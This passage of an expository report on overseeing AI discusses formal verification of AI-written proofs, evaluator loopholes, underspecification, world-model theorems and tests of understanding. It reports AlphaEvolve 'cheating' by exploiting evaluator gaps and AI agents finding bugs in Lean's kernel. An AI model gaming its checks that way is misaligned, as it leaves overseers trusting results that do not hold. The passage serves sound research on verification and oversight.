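Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that the formal statement is the one people care about. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, so nobody will ever get Lean to accept a proof of it. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

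A slip in the other direction is more dangerous. If a theorem's conditions accidentally contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, and the theorem is true only because it has no cases. Omitting a single word can also reverse an answer. The invariant subspace problem asks about closed subspaces, which contain every point that their members approach. Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that without the word "closed", every transformation has an invariant subspace. Any nonzero point and its images under repeated use of the transformation span such a subspace, which is too small to fill the Hilbert space.

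The Riemann hypothesis is well protected against this problem because experts had vetted its statement in Mathlib before anyone had a proof. Other statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Reading its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the trickiest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since most mistakes would have made the theorem false. That evidence would be weaker if the system that wrote the proof could also adjust the definitions until the proof worked.

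Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so.

A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the proof, though the written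 argument was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean results use five and derive their bounds differently. They argue that the Lean check supports the theorem but doesn't establish that the written steps are correct, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. This matters to an overseer whenever people intend to reuse the steps, for instance by applying the four-derivative lemma to another problem.

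### Searching for a checker's flaws

A weak checker that works well enough when people submit a few honest attempts may fail badly when a machine submits millions. Suppose one candidate in ten million is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also one in a million wrong answers. Out of ten million candidates, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones. About ten out of eleven accepted answers are therefore wrong, even though the checker rejects 99.9999% of wrong answers.

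This calculation assumes that wrong answers get through by luck. A search that learns from its scores can do worse, because it moves towards whatever the checker rewards. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. Like AlexNot, AlphaEvolve builds new programs from the better-scoring ones, but a language model writes the variants. An evaluator scores the mathematical object that each program constructs or finds.

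On 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. But Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which it found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was that the evaluator tested only selected points when a condition had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. A function can then pass the test but be negative between those points, just as the falling-body program with the extra term was right at 1, 2 and 3 seconds and wrong at 4.

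AlphaEvolve can end up with such a function without any notion of cheating, because its selection step keeps programs that exploit a gap if they score higher. Whoever writes the evaluator therefore has to prevent this. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, assigns mathematicians the job of designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Doing that well takes some understanding of the subject, so checking results still requires understanding, but from the person who builds the evaluator rather than from the system.

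One remedy is to use a loose evaluator to guide the search and a strict one to decide what to accept. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third wrote the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A loophole in AlphaEvolve's evaluator would have wasted effort but could not have produced a false theorem.

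Lean's kernel is software, and in 2026 AI agents began to find bugs in it. In response, Lean now comes with four more kernels, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if it had affected that particular proof. Another kernel, con-ron, repeats con-leche's method in a different programming language. Breitner, who supervised the work, has never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to try. If a theorem has passed all of these kernels, an error is more likely to be in its statement than in the checking.

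### The next answer

Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs and Lean accepts ten, all of them correct. Anyone who sees only those ten sees a perfect record. The record would also be perfect if Lean had accepted 990, or if the system had typed at random until some proofs passed. Because the checker removes the failures, the accuracy of the accepted proofs reflects the checker and not the system. If the system's next proof goes to a user unchecked, its chance of being right may be about 1%.

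An overseer who also sees the rejections can estimate how often the system is right, at least on problems of the same kind. Idrissi doubts that even a good estimate would justify ending the checks. A system may do worse after an update, on another subject, or on problems that reach it by a new route, and without continued checks nobody would notice. He recommends regular independent audits to catch errors and keep the evidence for trust up to date.

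The Riemann proof is good evidence that Claude, with an expert guiding it and Lean rejecting its errors, can do extraordinary mathematics. A hospital that wanted to use Claude's advice on drug doses would have neither the expert's months of guidance nor a program that rejects wrong doses. The 17 million lines give the hospital no reason to think that the ability carries over, so it would need other evidence.

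## Whether any behavioural test could be enough in principle

A hospital that has no way to check an AI system's advice has to rely on tests of the system, which it can keep making wider and harder. The evidence on whether such tests could ever be enough is mixed. In experiments, systems with the same score on familiar cases have behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones. But theorems show that a system that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain an accurate model of its surroundings.

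### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose every traffic light in a set of training pictures has its red lamp at the top. The rules "stop when the red lamp is on" and "stop when the top lamp is on" give the same answers on all the pictures, and on any test that uses lights of the same design. They differ only at a light mounted upside down. Nothing in the training favours either rule, so accidents of training determine which one a system learns.

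In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, the familiar cases that developers set aside for testing.

One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. While almost everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infected people therefore grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and forecasters can estimate only this difference from early counts. The rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.25 and D is 20 and when β is 1.2 and D is 1, so infections double every three and a half days in both versions. But the first version predicts that 48% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 1.5%.

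D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, and these differed only in the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, on degraded ones, and on pictures of objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

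| Test pictures | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies of ResNet-50 would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on degraded ones. The larger model did better on every test, but its copies' scores varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

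The fall in average accuracy is a separate problem, because all the copies share it. The pneumonia models that recognised the hospital had this kind of fault, since recognising it improved their scores. With underspecification, some of the models that score equally well may be sound, but the developer can't tell from the test which ones are.

Later studies have found similar differences. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech-recognition model that differed only in their random seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of one another on familiar recordings. On a different collection, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst.

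The problem may be less severe in larger language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 training runs of small language models so that researchers could study the effects of the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models with different seeds diverge sharply at one stage of training. Larger models then slowly come back into agreement, while smaller ones never do. Agreement is less reliable on rare words than on common ones, so high average agreement should only partly reassure an overseer worried about unusual cases.

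An overseer with several copies of a model can at least compare their answers. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of the pictures with unusual settings. The overseer doesn't need to know the right answers to measure disagreement, so they can use it to detect trouble in a new setting. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may have learned the same wrong rule.

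### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It observes some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and receives a payoff U. Someone may first change the surroundings, for example by fixing one of the variables, and the agent knows what the change was. Its regret δ is the expected payoff it loses by not making the best decision:

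δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. The theorem supposes that the agent's regret stays below δ after every change to a single variable and every random mixture of such changes. Its decisions then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. For each variable v, the model's probabilities P′ satisfy

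|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't itself alter whatever determines the payoff, and that the best decision depends on the surroundings. It also excludes a few finely balanced cases.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Woodward's barometer can illustrate this. Suppose that taking shelter carries a loss of 1 and being caught in a storm a loss of 4, so sheltering is best when the chance of a storm is above 1/4. An examiner pushes the needle down and, with probability q, also causes a storm. (The theorem allows such changes even if nobody could make them.) If p is the chance of a storm when someone only pushes the needle, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p.

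The examiner raises q from zero and notes the value at which the agent starts to shelter. If that value is 1/16, then 1/16 + (15/16)p = 1/4, so the agent is using 0.2 for p, which is correct if storms come on 20% of days. An agent that mistook the pushed needle for a real warning would use 0.8 for p and shelter even when q is zero. It would then lose 1 by sheltering instead of an average of 0.8 by not sheltering, a regret of 0.2.

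### Reaching many goals requires a predictive model

A second theorem covers agents that act over many steps. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe the agent's surroundings as a finite set of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P, which depends on s, a and s′ and doesn't change over time. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions and chooses between them without randomness. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any good enough approximation of these probabilities.

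A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n,

P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success | best policy).

An examiner can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

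|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an error of at most 0.02 if it does so up to a depth of 10,001.

The bound is much less reassuring about rare events. If an accident has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the permitted error at a depth of 101 is more than four times that probability, even for a perfect agent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that treats the accident as impossible.

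The proof uses bets. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3 at each try. The examiner gives the robot the goal of either pressing the left button and then having the door open at most k times in ten tries, or pressing the right button and then having it open more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best agent therefore presses the right button when k is 0, 1 or 2, and the left button from 3 upwards. An examiner who sees the switch at 3 can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 1,000 tries, the range narrows to a width of about 0.001. The agent has to press a button before it touches the door, so it can't learn the probability during the test.

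An imperfect agent may pick the worse option when the two are nearly equal, which blurs the switching point. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below one half. An agent that decided every such bet by coin toss would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door.

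### Why one-step agents are exempt

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model to be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state. Suppose one door opens 30% of the time when pushed and another opens 20% of the time. An agent that wants a door open at once should push the first. It should make the same choice if the figures are 90% and 80%, so the choice shows which door is more likely to open but not how likely either is to open.

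In the proof's extreme case, every action has the same effects, so every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. A perfect one-step policy is therefore compatible with any value of a given probability. Goals with several steps reveal more because the agent must compare the probabilities of different long sequences of outcomes.

### Familiar cases and wide tests

These results are compatible because underspecification arises when the test covers only familiar cases, while the theorems assume success over a very wide range of goals or changes. If two agents in the same environment both meet a theorem's assumption, the probabilities an examiner extracts from each are close to the true ones, and so close to each other.

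A single well-chosen question can separate models that agree on all the data. One such question is what would happen early in the epidemic if isolation halved D, the time for which people are infectious. In the version with β = 0.25, D falls from 20 days to 10 and infections still grow, at a rate of 0.15 a day. In the version with β = 1.2, D falls from 1 day to 0.5 and infections shrink at a rate of 0.8 a day. A trial of isolation in one town would show which model was wrong, even though both matched the early counts.

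It also matters whether the test varies the goals or the surroundings. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent in fixed surroundings can pursue any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It might know how air pressure and a barometer's needle will both change after each of its actions, but not that the pressure moves the needle. This missing knowledge shows only when someone interferes with the needle. Adapting to new surroundings therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old ones, so success on many varied tasks in one hospital may be poor evidence of how a system will perform in another.

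### How many tests it would take

As stated, the second theorem assumes success at every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes shows that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n, so nobody could test them all. But the proof needs only a small set of bets for each combination of state, action and next state. Cifuentes also gives a version in which every goal offers a choice between just two sequences.

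A world with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations. An examiner who halves the range of k each time needs about ten bets to find a switching point among 1,000 tries, so testing every combination takes about 20,000 bets, which is easy for a computer. But a world that takes 30 yes-or-no facts to describe has about a billion states, and with five actions it has nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. At a million bets a second, making just one bet on each would take about 180,000 years.

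*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of success at every goal with a limit on the average regret over the bets. This is an improvement, because an examiner can estimate an average from a random sample. But the paper's conclusion is also about an average, taken over all combinations of state, action and next state. In a world with a billion states, almost all of these combinations are impossible or very unlikely. A model that gave every combination a probability of zero would have an average error of one in a billion, so a low average error is little evidence that a model is accurate about the events that matter.

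The assumption is also hard to check, because measuring regret requires knowing how well the best possible agent would have done, which depends on the probabilities the test is supposed to reveal. A 99% success rate would show that regret is low without those probabilities, since no agent can exceed 100%. But the informative bets are close to even, so the best agent wins only slightly more than half of them. An examiner can look up the probabilities in a simulated world, but not in a real setting such as a hospital ward.

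An examiner can instead assume only that the agent plans well according to its own model. Richens and colleagues note that the same bets then recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. An overseer could check the recovered model against known facts for mistakes.

The theorems also depend on what the agent can see. Cifuentes extends the second one to agents with a partial view and shows that an agent can do as well as possible at the bets even if all states look the same to it. It can choose the right button and then wander at random, because it will eventually reach every state, but it may not be able to tell that it has achieved the goal. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it doesn't need to know the underlying probabilities. Nayebi proves that agents with a partial view still need some memory and predictive structure, but only enough to make the distinctions that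 the tests reward.

### A world model is compatible with search

Suppose a program has an accurate simulator and enough time. It can try every plan in the simulator, pick the one with the highest chance of success, and so meet the assumption of the second theorem. The theorem correctly implies that the program's choices encode a world model. The same result would apply to an agent that found the right plan immediately by understanding the principles, because the theorem places no condition on how an agent arrives at its choices.

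The agent that Richens and colleagues tested was a planner of this kind. It estimated the probabilities in a random 20-state world from between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, then worked out the best choice for each goal. The average error of the model they recovered from its choices fell from about 0.17 to 0.03 as its experience and the depth of the goals increased, although the agent failed some goals completely. The experiment shows that an examiner can recover a model from behaviour even when the theorem's assumption fails. It is not evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one, because the designers built this agent to learn one.

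The theorem does exclude search by trial and error during the test. A robot that knows nothing about the door can't discover the right button by pushing the door many times, because it has to press the button first. It could still do all its trying beforehand or in a simulator. So a good result shows that the agent already has information about its surroundings.

A look-up table could also meet the assumption by listing the best action for every goal and history, much as Block's machine lists a reply to every conversation. The table would contain the probabilities only in the sense that an examiner could calculate them from its entries. Richens and colleagues accept this sort of limit, saying that their proof shows that a policy encodes a model but doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows.

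Having a model may fall short of understanding for other reasons. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use case studies from the philosophy of science to question whether world models capture human-level understanding. Nayebi proves a more specific limit on questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered on their own. The probabilities are the same either way, so even a perfect agent's choices can't show whether the drug saved a patient who took it and recovered.

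Ability theorists can say that the planner and its simulator together understand their surroundings. Their opponents can accept that the system has a world model and still deny that it understands. Testing both systems on more goals would not settle the dispute, because the planner could always make the same choice as the agent that grasps the principles. To tell the two apart, an examiner would need a different kind of evidence, such as how many plans each tried before choosing.

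## What tests of consistency and transfer have found

The theorems about agents assume success over a wider range of goals than anyone can fully test. Experimenters have asked narrower questions, such as whether a system can use a concept it can define, and whether what it learned on one task helps with another.

### Defining a concept and using it

An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is usually enough to test people, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each leads to predictable mistakes. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about syllables exposes the misunderstanding.

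Mancoridis and colleagues define this formally. Let f be the rule a person uses to decide whether a text is a correct definition or example of a concept, and let f* be the correct rule. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any person whose f agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. This works only because the set of rules people might follow is small. A language model might follow a rule that no person would, answer every keystone question correctly, and still answer other questions incorrectly. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

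In their main experiment the keystone was a definition. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it went on to three tasks:

- Classifying, which means saying whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games that economics PhD students had devised, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled.
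- Generating, which means producing an example under constraints, such as a game in which one particular player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.
- Editing, which means changing an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate to give guessing a score of 1. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The doubled figure shows how far they were from guessing, but anyone who reads it as an error rate will think they were wrong more often than right. The doubling applies only to classification, so the 0.40 figures need no correction.

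A more serious objection is that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. This only slightly raised the share of concepts for which a model that met the keystone also got ten further questions right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would reach it for only about 35% of concepts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

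### Whether a model agrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, or it may have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether its text was an example. They again doubled the rate of mismatches, and they call the result incoherence. Before doubling, the rate was 32% for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

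The last two models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may explain the difference. GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't. Finding a rhyme is harder than checking one, and a model that drafts its answer can try several words and discard the bad ones. GPT-4o's failure may therefore have been partly a lack of search. But reasoning before answering did not reliably help models use concepts. DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, against 36% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that answers more directly.

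In another test, each model answered questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. After a correct answer, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers, some of which it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because any disagreement means the answer or the grade was wrong. But a slip in arithmetic also counts, so "a lower bound on errors" is a safer description.

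All these models are now about two years old. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran similar tests of self-agreement on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When GPT-5.2 wrote a valid example of a concept, it later accepted the example about 93% of the time, and it rejected its own invalid examples about 85% of the time. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 96% and 87%. These figures are much better than GPT-4o's in 2025, though the concepts were different. The study measures self-agreement, so it doesn't show whether newer models have closed the gap between defining a concept and using it.

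Newer models still had weaknesses. One test asked a model to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer the new question. GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only slightly more often than it would have by guessing, although the sample was small. The error could be in either step, since the model may have left a correct option in place when it changed the question.

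A model can also agree with itself and still be wrong. The person who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 pattern will write incorrect haikus and approve every one. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-agreement with how often they repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for benchmark scores. The study included only ten models, too few to show why, but an overseer should not treat a model's approval of its own medical advice as a safety check.

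### A taxi driver without a map

To test whether a model has learned a whole structure and not just single concepts, researchers need a subject where they know every right answer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of road. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn of a taxi ride from its start, its destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

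Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks produced for new pairs of places were possible. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, and the researchers could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity in 91% of cases.

A model's ability to produce legal turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different positions may allow the same choices for hundreds of moves before any difference shows.

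They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, whatever can follow one can follow the other, so a network with a map should accept the same continuations for both. On this measure, where a true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. For routes that reach different places, the researchers checked whether the network recognised the continuations that are possible from only one of those places. The shortest-route network scored 0.20 and the random-route network scored 1.00.

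Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the third network's routes. It included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Occasional random errors can't explain this, because routes from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map.

Finally, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

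| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on routes with simulated traffic | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data were about 40 steps long, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would affect roughly a third of them. About a third of the routes failed, which suggests that the first network seldom recovered from even one detour. The third network handled detours well even though its map contained impossible streets, so a flawed map does not always mean fragile behaviour. Its training on random routes had covered places and approaches that never appear on shortest routes.

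These networks were fairly small and trained only on directions, so although the experiment shows that good predictions don't guarantee a coherent map, it doesn't show that current language models lack one. Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. It solved every puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so this result is only a reason to repeat the test on newer ones.

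### The inductive-bias probe

Knowledge of a physical law should help with more than one kind of problem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a network carries such knowledge to new tasks. The test relies on the fact that a few examples fit many rules, so a learner must favour some rules when it goes beyond the examples. This preference is its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newton's laws should favour rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

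The simplest version of the probe concerns a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. The network has learned to predict sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay". The probe then works as follows:

1. The examiner decides what the network ought to be tracking, in this case the walker's current position.
2. The examiner invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the position, for example by tossing a coin to label each position 0 or 1.
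3. For each task, the examiner trains a fresh copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
4. Each copy labels sequences that were not among its examples.
5. The examiner compares the labels across all the copies. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so each copy should give them the same label. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels.

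The examples may be consistent with several labels, so the probe scores a network on whether it treats equivalent cases alike. For planets, where the quantities vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a reference program that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999. But on the probe, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

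Vafa and colleagues next trained the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best matched them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The network may not have been computing that formula, because the search will return a formula for any set of bad predictions. But the same search recovered Newton's law from the reference program's predictions, so it can find the law when predictions follow it.

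The results for the board game Othello are more mixed. A transformer trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal one. On the probe, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, no better than an untrained network (0.71 and 0.84). But the trained network had evidently learned something useful about the board, because when both networks learned a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one reached 75%.

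Vafa and colleagues suggest that the Othello network had learned just enough about the board to determine the legal moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. This is compatible with Freeborn's conclusion that an Othello network has a model of the board and uses it. The model may be good enough for the task the network learned it for but too coarse for other tasks.

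In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the planetary failure to how the experiment represented space. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Neighbouring symbols began with unrelated internal codes, so the network had to learn which places were close together, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not compute a force that depends on 1/r².

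They gave a network ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to its training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step Δt, physics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

Liu and colleagues found that a network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, and so the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. They could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999 when it was given two positions. With a hundred, the R² was only about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

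So the original result does not show that transformers can't learn Newtonian forces. As with Freeborn's version of Kepler's problem, the designers' choices strongly influenced what the network learned. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, so a developer choosing by score would have picked the less Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up, in which the strength of gravity never varied. Reading a force from a network's activity is also weaker evidence than seeing the network use that force on a new task.

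Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the forces at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. However, the instructions did not say that the missing numbers were forces, so the models may have learned the law but failed to see that it applied. Newer models have replaced all three.

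### Changing the words or the premises

An easier test is to ask the same question in a different way. According to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, researchers who tested 11 language models found that changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question could change the scores. Reordering the options doesn't change the knowledge required, so a system that relied only on that knowledge would score the same.

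In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 MMLU questions. One version was a paraphrase, and the other referred to things indirectly, as one might write "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" for Abraham Lincoln. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions.

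A drop like this could mean that a model had recognised the familiar wording without knowing the answer. But an indirect question is also harder, because the reader has to work out who or what it is about before answering. Some of the versions GPT-4o wrote may also have been unclear or wrong. GPT-4o lost nothing on the indirect versions and gained nine points on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give both versions to people who know the subject and see how much their scores fall.

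The numbers may also be unreliable. The average drop on indirect questions is 7.0 points when calculated by model but 11.5 points when calculated from the paper's averages by subject, though both should cover the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing among four options, though it normally does far better on MMLU. In another of the paper's experiments, it never filled in a missing word correctly, while each of the other models did so at least half the time. These low scores probably reflect a fault in how the experimenters collected its answers rather than a lack of knowledge. All six models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

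A score that holds steady when questions are reworded would not prove understanding either. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish memorising exact wording from learning associations that survive a paraphrase. One of their examples asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. A model can pick the right option, "populated areas", just by associating it with "people", however the question is worded.

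Changing a premise is a harder test of such associations because it makes the familiar answer wrong. In a well-known riddle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. If the farmer has only a goat, and the boat has room for it, one crossing is enough. A system that repeats the old solution will include unnecessary crossings.

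Recent models do well on short questions of this kind. *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026), a small independent project, gave 94 modified riddles, wording traps and common-sense questions to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Every run scored 92 or 93. Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for comparing the models or for judging how they would do on longer and less familiar problems.

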